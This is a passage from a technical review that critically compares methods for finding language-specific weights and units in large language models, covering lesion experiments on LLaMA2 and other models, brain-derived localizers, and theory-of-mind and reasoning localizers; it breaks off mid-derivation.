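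That result concerns only the very top of the ranking. A core region of 1% contains 10,000 weights per million, and its overlap with an equally large set of the largest weights could still be considerable. This overlap would be easy to measure. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes a procedure for image classifiers that ranks every weight by absolute value, divides the ranking into intervals, and tests by set overlap and by removal how much of the network's accuracy each interval accounts for. Applied to LLaMA2, this procedure would show how much of the core region can be found from the weights' absolute values alone, without text in any language.

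The row and column pattern may also result from how gradients are computed. Aguilar notes that the gradient of each entry in a weight matrix is its input activation times the gradient at its output. If one input coordinate has very large activations, every weight in the column that multiplies it tends to have a large gradient. A concentrated region would then appear whether the text was Russian prose or computer code, so its shape is not evidence that the region is devoted to language.

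### The core region

To remove the core region, the group zeroed the highest-scoring 3% of weights in each matrix except the token embedding table. Because they took the same share from every matrix, they could not learn whether language depends more on some layers than on others.

Across 11 languages, the perplexity of the damaged 7B model ranged from about 40,000 in Vietnamese to 322,000 in Japanese. Removing the lowest-scoring 3% of parameters barely changed Arabic perplexity, which went from 6.771 to 6.772, while removing a random 3% raised it to 7.9. The 13B model showed the same pattern. The group tested only LLaMA2, but Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score on six models in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* and saw Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rise from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

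The figure of 40,000 does not hold for all 30 languages in the full results. English, which is not among the 11, reached about 16,600 in the 7B model, and Malay about 22,600. These are still complete failures, but such numbers don't measure how much language is left. For English, removing 1% of the weights gave about 513,000, removing 3% gave 16,600, and removing 5% gave 46,200. The drop between 1% and 3% presumably occurred because the model became less confident in its wrong predictions, since losing more weights cannot have restored some of its English.

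The finding that removing the lowest-scoring weights is harmless is also less informative than it looks, because the score was designed to give low values to weights that are nearly zero or almost never affect the output. The random control is more useful because it shows that most sets of 3% of the weights are not vital.

Neither control shows that the vital weights are specific to language in the first sense, serving language rather than other abilities. The group computed the scores and measured the damage on ordinary text. Datta and colleagues used gradient times weight with benchmarks for coding, school mathematics and common sense, and found weights whose removal wrecked performance on those benchmarks. Removing about 1,500 weights from LLaMA3.2-3B brought most of the benchmark scores close to zero. After losing 8,000 weights, Qwen3-4B repeated "Greg" without end when asked how much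 each child gets if Greg splits $20 with three younger siblings. In another case the damaged model wrote fluently but divided the money by three, leaving out Greg. So the score finds weights that a model needs for many kinds of input, and finding such weights with Arabic or Korean text does not show that they are specific to language.

The group repeated its relearning test with the new region, and the objections from the first version still apply.

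### Regions for single languages

The second half of the study concerns the other sense of "language-specific", serving one language rather than another. For each of the six languages, the group took the 1% of weights with the highest scores in that language's training. It then removed every weight that also appeared in another language's set. For Russian,

Russian region = top 1% for Russian − (top 1% for Arabic ∪ Spanish ∪ Chinese ∪ Korean ∪ Vietnamese)

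where ∪ joins the five sets into one. If the Russian set were weights {1, 2, 3, 4}, the Spanish set {1, 2, 5} and the Arabic set {1, 6}, with nothing relevant in the rest, the Russian region would be {3, 4}. The subtraction is meant to take out the core region, since a weight that every language needs should be in all six sets.

The cut-off separates the languages more sharply than the scores do. A weight that narrowly makes the top 1% for Russian and narrowly misses it for Spanish counts as purely Russian, though it may matter almost equally to both. The resulting region holds weights that matter more for Russian than for the other five languages, but some may be useful for all six.

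Even so, the damage is strikingly selective. These are the results for the 7B model, with regions chosen from 100,000 samples per language:

| Region set to zero | Perplexity in that language | Other languages clearly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 12.1 → 41.4 | Ukrainian 9.4 → 22.6 |
| Arabic | 6.8 → 135.0 | Persian 6.5 → 43.4 |
| Spanish | 17.1 → 64.5 | Italian 14.9 → 27.0, Portuguese 15.3 → 26.9 |
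| Vietnamese | 5.8 → 27.8 | None |
| Korean | 5.0 → 13.1 | Japanese 10.9 → 15.1 |
| Chinese | 8.6 → 12.1 | Japanese 10.9 → 12.9 |

Removing the Russian region raised perplexity by less than 10% in the nine languages other than Russian and Ukrainian. The group did not remove a random set of the same size, but as a rough substitute, its other results include removing a random 1% of the weights, at least as many as in the Russian region. This left Russian perplexity at 12.1 and raised Ukrainian perplexity only to 9.8.

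This is better evidence of specificity than anything in the core-region experiments, because a model that had broken altogether would have failed in Spanish and Korean too. Russian is also much less damaged here, with a perplexity of 41 compared with 170,000 without the core region. The model still predicts Russian far better than chance.

### Shared grammar or shared script

The group suggests that Ukrainian is harmed along with Russian because both are Slavic languages with similar sentence structure. They also share the Cyrillic alphabet, so this pair cannot show whether grammar or script is responsible, though some of the other languages can.

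The results for Arabic and Persian suggest that script affects which languages share a region. Persian is an Indo-European language, more closely related to Spanish and Russian than to Arabic, and its grammar is very different from Arabic's. But it uses a version of the Arabic alphabet and has borrowed many Arabic words. Removing the Arabic region multiplied Persian perplexity by almost seven, a larger factor than for Ukrainian when the Russian region was removed.

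Sharing an alphabet with Spanish is not enough to make a language depend heavily on the Spanish region. Vietnamese also uses Latin letters, yet its perplexity rose only from 5.8 to 6.1, while perplexity rose much more for Italian and Portuguese. Grammar could explain the difference, but so could vocabulary. Spanish, Italian and Portuguese have thousands of similar words, which the tokenizer will often split into the same pieces, whereas Vietnamese words and accented letters have little in common with Spanish ones.

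The strongest evidence for the role of grammar comes from Korean. Its region affected Japanese, which has a different script but also puts the verb at the end and marks the roles of nouns with particles. Japanese perplexity rose by 38%, compared with 7% for Chinese. The next-largest rise was 16% for Persian, the only other language of the 11 that normally puts the verb last. The group does not comment on this. The Persian effect is small and could easily be a coincidence, though perplexity also rose by 13% when the region came from only 10,000 samples.

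Removing the Chinese region also damaged the model's Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese but has quite different grammar. So the regions probably contain some weights tied to characters and common word pieces and others tied to structure. Perplexity cannot separate them, because a wrong character and a wrong verb ending both raise it. A cleaner test would use one language in two scripts. Serbian, for example, is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so one could find a region using Cyrillic text, remove it, and measure the damage on the same sentences in Latin letters.

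### The Arabic exam

The group also tested whether losing a language's region affects a task other than predicting text, using ArabicMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in Arabic. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 25.6% to 1.5% without the Arabic region, but was 26.7% without the Vietnamese region.

The fall in score greatly overstates the damage to the model's Arabic. The test excluded every question whose correct answer was A, so a model that always answered A would score 0% regardless of its Arabic ability. The damaged model's average probability for A rose from 0.36 to 0.64.

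The intact model also had little accuracy to lose. If the damaged model had lost all its Arabic and guessed evenly among the four options, it would still have scored about 25%, so its score of 1.5% must come from a preference for certain answer letters. On the omitted questions, the damaged model may well have done better than the intact one. Accuracy on the whole exam, with the options shuffled, would have been far more informative.

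The preference for A is still a real effect of the lesion, and it was weaker in English. On MMLU, a similar exam in English, accuracy fell from 42.5% to 39.3% without the Arabic region and to 39.7% without the Vietnamese one. Perhaps a model that can no longer process the question defaults to the most familiar answer. A single example gives more direct evidence of lost Arabic. Given the start of a sentence about 365 days and 12 months, the model without its Arabic region produced repetitive nonsense in Arabic but finished the sentence correctly in English and Chinese.

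### Freezing the core region

If the core region supports all languages, keeping it fixed should help a model remember old languages while it learns a new one. The group trained the 7B model on 100,000 Arabic sentences, once with all the weights free to change and once with the highest-scoring 5% frozen. At the higher of two learning rates, 0.00005, the final perplexities were:

| Language | All weights trained | Top 5% frozen |
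|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.566 | 3.557 |
| English | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Chinese | 563.4 | 90.8 |

Freezing did not hurt performance in Arabic, and it greatly reduced the damage to Chinese but did not prevent it. Chinese perplexity was below 10 before training and rose about tenfold even with freezing. At a learning rate of 0.000005, freezing made hardly any difference.

The benefit also went mostly to Chinese, which was one of the six languages used to select the frozen weights. The perplexity of English, which was not one of the six, improved only from 20.6 to 18.8, but English had suffered much less to begin with, so freezing had less damage to prevent. The clearest evidence that the frozen weights support language in general would be a large benefit for a badly forgotten language that was not used to select them.

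The Chinese experiment did not include a comparison with freezing a random 5% of the weights, even though random freezing can reduce forgetting by itself. In Aguilar's experiment with invented facts, the lowest score on older tests was 0.26 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.36 with attention frozen, and 0.43 with a random 35% of the feed-forward weights frozen as well. Freezing a random 5% would probably reduce forgetting much less, so the choice of weights most likely explains a good part of the Chinese result.

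However, the importance score may not be the best way to choose these parameters. It estimates the harm from removing a weight, which depends on the weight's size. Fine-tuning only moves weights a little, and the harm from a small movement does not depend on size. Aguilar's comparison fits this reasoning. The two rules that ignore size, squared gradients and input activity, kept the lowest score at about 0.5. A pruning score that multiplies weight size by input activity reached 0.46, and another pruning score was no better than random.

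Freezing a weight also does not preserve what it contributes to the model, because training the other weights changes the residual stream it reads from. This may partly explain why the model's Chinese deteriorated even with the core region frozen.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* warns that freezing scattered individual weights, as the Fudan group appears to have done, disrupts the features a matrix computes and itself causes forgetting. It proposes freezing whole columns instead. But in Aguilar's tests on Qwen3-1.7B, freezing individual weights chosen by input activity preserved old abilities about as well as the paper's method after 40 passes over the new facts, and better after 160. It also did better after 160 passes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the warning may not hold in general.

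The same work shows that a freezing result reveals little about language in the first sense. It adapted OLMo 2 models to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, and used examples of instructions and answers to select which columns to freeze. With those columns frozen, the 7B model's performance on English tasks fell by 3.4% on average, compared with 20.3% after full fine-tuning. Selecting columns at random or by weight size alone worked less well. Freezing the important weights protected many abilities, including following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and solving mathematics problems. The Fudan group measured only perplexity in three languages, so its result can't show whether the frozen weights serve language in particular or everything the model does.

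The experiment also bears on the idea that language weights change least during fine-tuning. If the core region stayed still on its own, freezing it should make almost no difference, yet at the higher learning rate it made a large one. The high-scoring weights may not be especially stable, or they may move very little relative to their size but still enough to do harm. For example, a weight of 0.5 that moves by 0.0005 changes by only 0.1%, but if it multiplies an activation of 200, the output shifts by 0.1. The group recommends that future work limit how far the core weights can move, which suggests that it no longer expects them to stay in place on their own.

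## Units that respond more to sentences than to non-words

The localizer approach compares activations without fine-tuning the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the neuroscientists' localizer to 18 language models, using the same sentences and non-words. They were looking for units that serve language rather than other abilities. Their stimuli and tests were all in English, so their results can't show whether the units serve one language or many.

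### Choosing the units

The stimuli are 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. One sentence is "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and one string begins "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs". The procedure has four steps:

1. Split each stimulus into tokens and cut it off after the twelfth.
2. Run the model on it and record the activation of every unit at the last token. Only there has the model seen the whole input.
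3. For each unit, compare the 240 activations on sentences with the 240 on non-words in a Welch t-test.
4. Rank the units by t-value and keep the top 1%.

This keeps 1,310 units in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and 368 in Gemma-2B. The comparison uses magnitudes, so an activation of −6 counts as a stronger response than one of 2.

The t-value divides the difference between the two averages by a measure of how uncertain that difference is:

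t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The subscript 1 stands for sentences and 2 for non-words, s² is the variance of the activations, and n is the number of stimuli. If a unit has magnitudes of 3, 5, 7 and 9 on four sentences and 2, 2, 4 and 4 on four strings of non-words, the means are 6 and 3, and the variances are 6.67 and 1.33. The t-value is 3 / √(1.67 + 0.33), or about 2.1. With 240 stimuli of each kind and the same means and variances, the t-value would be 16.4.

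A high t-value means that a difference is reliable, but the difference can still be small. A second invented unit has an average activation of 0.12 on sentences and 0.10 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on both. With 240 stimuli of each kind, its t-value is 21.9. It ranks above the first unit, although the difference between its averages is 150 times smaller.

The method also returns 1% of the units from any model, even one with no language network, because it selects whichever units have the highest t-values. Finding 1,310 "language units" is therefore not evidence of specialisation. That evidence has to come from testing what happens when the units are removed and how they respond to other stimuli.

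### Zeroing the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the chosen units in ten models and tested the models on three benchmarks. SyntaxGym has 30 sets of syntax tests. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs (guessing scores 50%). GLUE has eight tasks meant to test broader understanding, such as telling whether a film review is positive. As a control, they zeroed equally many random units from the rest of the model, three times over. These are the average scores of the ten models, in percent:

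| Condition | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80.8 | 82.7 | 56.5 |
| 0.125% zeroed: language units | 62.8 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| 0.125% zeroed: random units | 80.4 | 82.5 | 56.2 |
| 1% zeroed: language units | 34.4 | 58.7 | 41.3 |
| 1% zeroed: random units | 78.0 | 80.8 | 54.0 |

When AlKhamissi and colleagues lesioned 0.125% of units, they measured a Cohen's d of 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random units. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 is by convention a large effect.

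The averages combine very different results from different models. In Gemma-2B, 0.125% of units is 46, and zeroing them cut the SyntaxGym score from 80.2% to 38.2%. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, it is 163, and zeroing them left the SyntaxGym score unchanged and lowered the BLiMP score by about two points. LLaMA's SyntaxGym score fell to 54.1% only when 1% of its units were zeroed.

At 1%, the models no longer write coherent text. Before any units were zeroed, all of them completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with "of An O of An O of". With random units zeroed, both still gave the usual ending, but this is an easy test because a model can complete such a common phrase from memory.

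These outputs don't look like a loss of grammar alone. A model that had lost only its grammar should guess on BLiMP but still produce recognisable words on a sensible topic. After the same lesion, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct still preferred the grammatical sentence in 67% of BLiMP pairs, and Mistral-7B in 62%.

BLiMP scores above 50% can partly reflect factors other than grammar. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with random weights, which have never seen any text, score above chance on BLiMP and SyntaxGym combined. This may be because some test items contain sentences of different lengths, and a longer sentence usually gets a lower probability whatever its grammar.

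### Uneven damage across GLUE

The lesion sharply reduced performance on two GLUE tasks, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English) and SST-2 (judging the sentiment of film reviews). It reduced performance much less on QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and WNLI (identifying what a pronoun refers to). AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the last two tasks may rely more on units that are not specific to language.

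The problem with that explanation is that working out whether a sentence answers a question requires understanding both, so a model that has lost its language ability should fail at QNLI as well. The drop is more likely small because many of the models could barely do these tasks even when intact, and a score close to guessing cannot fall far. Falcon-7B, for example, scored 48.4% on GLUE when intact and 45.1% without its language units, while its BLiMP score fell from 80.4% to 55.4%.

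AlKhamissi and colleagues also count all three benchmarks as tests of formal competence, which is questionable for GLUE. GLUE tasks such as judging a review or matching an answer to a question are closer to what Mahowald and colleagues call functional competence. *From Language to Cognition*, by the same group as AlKhamissi and colleagues' paper, uses only BLiMP and SyntaxGym to test formal competence.

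### How good a control are random units?

The random lesions show that most sets of 1% of the units are not vital. But the random units match the language units only in number. They are spread evenly across the layers, about 41 in each layer of an 8B model, while the language units are more concentrated in some layers than others.

Several language units may also be the same coordinate counted at different layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a coordinate that separates sentences from non-words after layer 10 will often still do so after layer 11, and the method would then count it as two units. Zeroing that coordinate after each of ten consecutive layers repeatedly erases whatever the model adds to it. Randomly chosen units would seldom share a coordinate across consecutive layers. A fairer control would zero random coordinates in the same layers, and over the same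 stretches of consecutive layers, as the language units.

Even that would not answer the objection from Hanna and colleagues that the method may just have picked out outlier dimensions. Disturbing these dimensions disables a model regardless of their function.

### Responses to new stimuli

AlKhamissi and colleagues then measured how strongly the language units respond to material that had played no part in choosing them. They used four conditions from brain research:

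| Condition | Example | Real content words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | "The speech that the politician prepared was too long for the meeting" | Yes | Yes |
| Scrambled words | "In because new robbery soon every angry directions Tracy morning" | Yes | No |
| Jabberwocky sentences | "After the bonter melivered the perlen he messed to weer on colmition" | No | Yes |
| Scrambled non-words | "Was during cusarist fick prell pront the pome villpa and wornetist she" | No | No |

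The human language network responds most to sentences, less to scrambled words and Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled non-words. Averaged over ten models, the language units had a similar profile. They also responded less to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters than to natural language, with the number of tokens held equal. Random units had a different profile. (The language units also predict recordings from the human language network better than random units do, when the comparison uses a small number of units.)

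The units were selected because they respond more to sentences than to non-words, so finding the same pattern on new examples shows only that the selection generalises. Their weak response to equations and code is more informative, because it was not a selection criterion. It suggests that the units do not simply respond to anything orderly or meaningful.

A unit can respond weakly during a task and still be important for it. For example, a unit could have an activation of 6 on sentences and 2 on code, and later layers might depend on that weaker activation when processing code. A unit can also respond during a task that doesn't require it. The brain's language network, for instance, responds to a picture task that patients can do even when that network is damaged.

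### What else differs between sentences and non-words

Sentences and strings of non-words differ in grammar, but also in meaning, word frequency, word predictability, and how the tokenizer splits them. A unit could pass the t-test because of any one of these differences.

Some of this is intentional in brain research. The language network handles both word meanings and how words combine, so neuroscientists want a contrast that includes both. But people don't read tokens, and the brain localizer wasn't designed to control for them.

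AlKhamissi and colleagues matched the number of words across inputs and cut every input to twelve tokens to match the number of tokens too. Every word takes up at least one token, so all 480 inputs should end up with exactly twelve. This removes differences in length, but it cuts more from the non-words than from the sentences. Most common English words are a single token, so a sentence stays nearly whole, whereas non-words usually break into several tokens. If "momp", "frot" and "mogs" take two tokens each, "detlerence" takes three, and "ot" and "vo" take one each, the first six non-words use up eleven tokens, and the twelfth is the first piece of the seventh non-word, "elibonce".

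The method measures activations at this token. For the sentence, it might be the word "diplomacy" at the end of a complete statement. For the non-words, it is a fragment such as "el", in the middle of an invented word and halfway through the string. A unit that tracks only whether the current token is a whole word or a fragment, or only whether a clause is about to end, would separate the two sets very reliably without having to represent grammar or meaning.

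An earlier paper from the same group gives good reason to take tokenization seriously. *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied the localizer to networks with random weights, including a single attention layer applied twice and an untrained GPT2-XL. These networks had learned no words or grammar, yet their localized units had the brain-like profile across sentences, scrambled words, Jabberwocky and scrambled non-words.

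The profile appeared with byte-pair encoding, the usual tokenization method, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. It disappeared when each word was a single token, and also when the units were chosen at random.

They attribute this to byte-pair encoding, which gives the network information about how common a word is because rarer words take up more tokens. Tokenization could have this effect even with random weights, because short fragments recur across strings of non-words. Even if each fragment has a random vector, some units will have consistently different values on non-words than on sentences. The localizer then finds those units, and they behave the same way on new stimuli made from similar fragments.

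The language units of a trained model may still do more than detect tokens. Zeroing them does real damage, and a trained model has much more linguistic information for the localizer to find. But the brain-like profile is weaker independent evidence for a language network than it seemed, because it can also arise in an untrained network. Localization also hardly mattered in one analysis of the trained GPT2-XL, which measured how well patterns of activity distinguish the four conditions, since randomly chosen units gave a brain-like result too.

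### Better contrasts

The stimuli for a cleaner localizer already exist, because the four conditions used to test the units could also be used to choose them. The following table compares the original contrast with three alternatives:

| Contrast | Word frequency and tokens | Grammar | Meaning | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and non-words (original) | Different | Different | Different | Different |
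| Sentences and scrambled words | Similar | Different | Different for the whole, similar for single words | Different |
| Jabberwocky and scrambled non-words | Similar | Different | Little in either | Different |
| Grammatical sentence and ungrammatical partner | Nearly the same | Different | Nearly the same | Different |

Contrasting Jabberwocky with scrambled non-words would make a good localizer for sentence structure, since both consist of invented words and a few real ones such as "the" and "and". If the top 1% of units under this contrast were mostly the same as those under the original contrast, tokenization could not be the main reason they were selected.

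Later work uses the contrast in the last row. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares the acceptable sentences in BLiMP with their unacceptable partners to look for grammar units in bilingual models, and keeps the top 5% of units in each module. The sentences in a pair may differ by a single word, such as "never" and "ever", so frequency and tokenization can explain much less of the result. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies a localizer to grammatical agreement and finds that zeroing 0.5% of the units lowers performance by 5.3% on average, compared with 1.0% for random units.

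These contrasts test for something narrower than the original contrast does. The units that respond differently to "never" and "ever" in such a sentence may be responding only to the error, while the units that process ordinary sentences respond equally to both versions, so the comparison does not identify them.

None of the four contrasts controls for predictability. A grammatical sentence is nearly always easier to predict than the same words in a different order, so a unit that tracks the model's confidence would pass every test in the table. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the language units responded weakly to C++ code, which is some evidence against this explanation because code is often quite predictable. A more direct test would use word lists that are predictable but aren't sentences, such as the months of the year in order. Units that track confidence should respond strongly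 to these lists, while language units should respond weakly.

### Localizers for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localizers from neuroscience on ten models trained to follow instructions, to look for units for abilities that the brain handles outside its language areas. The first is for the multiple demand network, a set of brain areas that become more active as a task gets harder. It contrasts 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. The second is for theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes or wants. It contrasts ten stories in which a person holds a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text, which also misrepresents the world but involves nobody's beliefs. For both, they averaged activations over all tokens instead of using only the last.

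They then zeroed the top 1% of units from each localizer and concluded that three of the ten models had specialised reasoning units and four had specialised theory-of-mind units.

The evidence for reasoning units is weaker than that count suggests. The test was MATH, a set of four-option multiple-choice mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected lesioning the reasoning units to do the most harm on the hardest problems, and they name Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct as one of three models that fit this pattern. But its score fell from 52.3% to 38.4% on the easiest problems and only from 31.9% to 27.3% on the hardest. The drops for the other two models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct, don't grow steadily with difficulty either.

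This is partly because guessing gives 25%, so Phi could not have lost much more on the hardest problems. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat also had little room to fall, since it averaged only 29.4% before the lesion. Still, the lesion lowered Phi's average score considerably, while zeroing random units slightly raised it. The localizer found units that matter for these problems, but the results give little reason to think that they matter more when a problem is harder.

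The theory-of-mind results are better in the models where the method worked. The test, ToMi, uses short stories in which somebody moves an object. If a character was out of the room, the correct answer to where that character will look is the old location, and if the character was watching, it is the new one. These are the results for two models:

| Model and lesion | False belief | True belief |
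|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, intact | 81.0% | 75.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, theory-of-mind units zeroed | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, random units zeroed | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, intact | 50.7% | 86.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, theory-of-mind units zeroed | 17.8% | 98.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, random units zeroed | 17.8% | 96.9% |

In LLaMA-3.1, the lesion lowered accuracy only on questions about false beliefs, which is the selective effect one would hope for. In Phi, a random lesion had the same effect as the targeted one. The damaged model's score of 17.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that it usually named the object's current location rather than becoming uncertain about what people believe. LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct did this even without a lesion and scored 10% on false-belief questions, so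 a lesion could hardly reveal a theory of mind in that model.

Ten stories of each kind are also very few for choosing among more than 100,000 units. Even if no unit responded differently to the two kinds of story, about 1% would have a t-value above 2.6 by chance. Many of the selected units could therefore be noise. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the small number of stories is why the theory-of-mind units are scattered over so many layers.

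The group later tested its localizers on a model it had built with separate modules for different abilities, so it knew in advance which module each localizer should find (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*). The language localizer consistently picked units in the language module, and the arithmetic localizer mainly picked units in the logic module. The theory-of-mind localizer missed the social module, which the group again attributes to the small number of stimuli. This is good evidence that the language localizer can find a language module in a model that has one, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary model has one.

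### More stories and stricter controls

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed the shortage of stimuli by having GPT-5 write 1,400 new ones, modelled on those from brain research. Some of the controls match their targets very closely. In one set, the target and the control tell the same story about two people dividing money and differ only in the question that follows. The target question is about what one of them believes, and the control question is about how much that person will receive.

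They also changed the selection to keep only units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1% of units, so the method could return fewer units or none. For stimuli with several control conditions, they tried a stricter rule that scores each unit by its lowest t-value across all pairs of target and control conditions. For example, a unit with t-values of 9, 7 and 0.5 against three controls scores 0.5.

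The choice of rule considerably changed which units the localizer selected. The strict and ordinary rules shared only half of their units for one group of stories and two thirds for another. Yet no credible difference was found in how much harm zeroing each set did. Zeroing quite different sets of units can therefore do similar damage, so a damaging lesion doesn't prove that the localizer chose the right units.

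Across 20 models, zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical model. This was only 0.06 more than zeroing units that did not distinguish the stories, so most of the harm seems to come from zeroing units, regardless of which ones. In the models also tested on other abilities, zeroing the theory-of-mind units harmed entity tracking (keeping track of what is where in a text) about as much as theory of mind. A model that loses track of where an object is will also get wrong where a character thinks it is.

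Researchers could apply the same strict rule to language, counting a unit as a language unit only if it responds more to sentences than to each of scrambled words, Jabberwocky, code and equations. A unit that detects only word fragments would fail, because sentences and scrambled words contain about the same number of them.

### The dissociation seen in patients

Aphasia shows that people can lose language and keep other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that they cannot show this in a language model. They write that a model without its language units cannot understand the sentences it receives, so it fails every task presented in words. A patient can look at a chessboard or follow a gesture, but a language model's only input is text.

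If a lesioned model fails a reasoning problem, it may have lost the ability to reason or only the ability to read the question, which limits what the lesions can prove.

A model can continue "86 + 15 =", a sequence of numbers or a piece of C++ code without reading any English sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured how strongly the language units respond to equations and code. The missing experiment is to zero those units and test whether the model can still continue the equations and code.

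By contrast, a model without its reasoning or theory-of-mind units can still take a grammar test. Tsvilodub and colleagues removed the theory-of-mind units they had identified and found no credible drop on BLiMP, a grammar test, or SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. However, the effect on these tests was not credibly smaller than the effect on tasks about implied meaning, such as irony, so the result does not show that removing the units leaves language intact.

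## What the two approaches measure, assume and cost

AlKhamissi and colleagues say that their localizer, unlike the earlier method of Zhao and colleagues, needs no extra training and builds on established neuroscience research. Avoiding training saves a lot of computation, though only one of the two fine-tuning methods requires training the model. The neuroscience research justifies the choice of stimuli but few of the other choices.

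| | Least relative change | Importance score | Localizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100,000 text samples in each of six languages | The same | 240 English sentences and 240 strings of non-words |
| Computation | Full fine-tuning in each language | Full fine-tuning in each language, adding up scores | 480 short inputs, no training |
| What it selects | 1% of all weights | 1% of the weights in each matrix | 1% of units |
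| Assumption | Weights that hold language barely move during training on new text | Weights that matter for predicting text are language weights | Units that serve language respond more to sentences |
| Comparison condition | None | None for the core region, other languages for single-language regions | Non-words |

### The price of training

The localizer uses 480 inputs of twelve tokens each, or 5,760 tokens in total. The six fine-tuning runs use 600,000 samples. If a sample averages 200 tokens, that is 120 million tokens, about 20,000 times as many. Training on a token also takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass alone, and it needs far more memory. A 7B model occupies about 13 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and training all its weights with Adam typically takes about eight times that. Cui and colleagues, who used the importance score on six models, stopped at about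 14 billion parameters because full fine-tuning takes so many resources.

Relative change requires training because it compares a weight's values before and after. The importance score needs only a gradient, which can be computed for any finished model on any text. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) computed a similar score, gradient times activation, for the neurons of 17 finished models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran out of memory on models with 14 billion or more parameters until they stopped storing gradients for the weights and kept only those for the activations. Scoring weights needs the weight gradients, so it can't save memory this way, but it still requires no training. AlKhamissi and colleagues' objection therefore applies fully to the 2023 method and much less to the 2024 one.

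The localizer takes more manual work to apply to a new language, because someone has to write matched sentences and pronounceable non-words for it. Fine-tuning uses ordinary text, which already exists in hundreds of languages.

### How much neuroscience settles

One advantage of using stimuli from brain research is that neuroscientists chose them for another purpose, so nobody could have picked them for giving good results in a language model. The same stimuli also work for every model, which makes models easier to compare.

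But brain research does not determine which token to measure, whether to ignore the sign of an activation, or what counts as a unit. It also does not support selecting the top 1% of units from anywhere in the model, since the brain localizer selects voxels separately within each of five areas. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* handles this uncertainty well by repeating its main analyses with 0.5% and 5% of units and by searching the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks separately.

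The choice of ranking method can determine which neurons a study finds. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number. When they ranked neurons by how closely activation followed the number in a straight line, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rose or fell. When they allowed a curve, they also found neurons in every model that respond most to some middle value, which the straight-line ranking could not have detected however common they were.

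### What "1%" refers to

In LLaMA-2-7B, 1% of the parameters is about 67 million weights. Zhao and colleagues select them from the model as a whole, while *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* selects 1% of each matrix outside the embedding table, about 65 million weights in total. A single-language region is smaller than 1% because weights shared with other languages are excluded.

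For the localizer, 1% of either LLaMA-2-7B or LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct is 1,310 units, and 1% of the 13B model, which has 40 × 5,120 = 204,800 units, is 2,048. These units can come from any layer, so most of them could be in a few layers. Selecting a fixed share of each matrix prevents this.

Both approaches severely damage these two models. Zeroing 1% of the units in the 7B model lowered its SyntaxGym score from 81.1% to 26.8% and its BLiMP score from 85.6% to 56.0%. Zeroing just 163 units lowered its SyntaxGym score to 46.1%. The 13B model was more robust at first, scoring 78.6% on SyntaxGym after losing 256 units, but its score fell to 23.9% after it lost 1,024. We cannot tell whether damaging the least-changed 1% of weights was worse, because AlKhamissi and colleagues report no perplexities and the Fudan group reports no grammar scores.

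### How a unit relates to weights

Relating units to weights requires a convention for rows and columns. The Fudan papers put the vector to the left of the matrix, so each row belongs to one input and each column to one output. (PyTorch, a common software library, stores matrices the other way round, and Aguilar's point about large gradients in a column assumes that layout.)

In the Fudan convention, column j of the attention output and down matrices writes to coordinate j of the residual stream, and row j of the query, key, value, gate and up matrices reads from it. Each feed-forward block in LLaMA-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, so in every layer 4,096 + 11,008 = 15,104 weights write to a given coordinate and 34,304 read from it.

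Let hₖ[j] be the value of coordinate j after layer k. In layer i, let aᵢ be the values that enter the attention output matrix, and mᵢ the activations of the neurons. Let oᵢ and dᵢ be column j of the output and down matrices. Then

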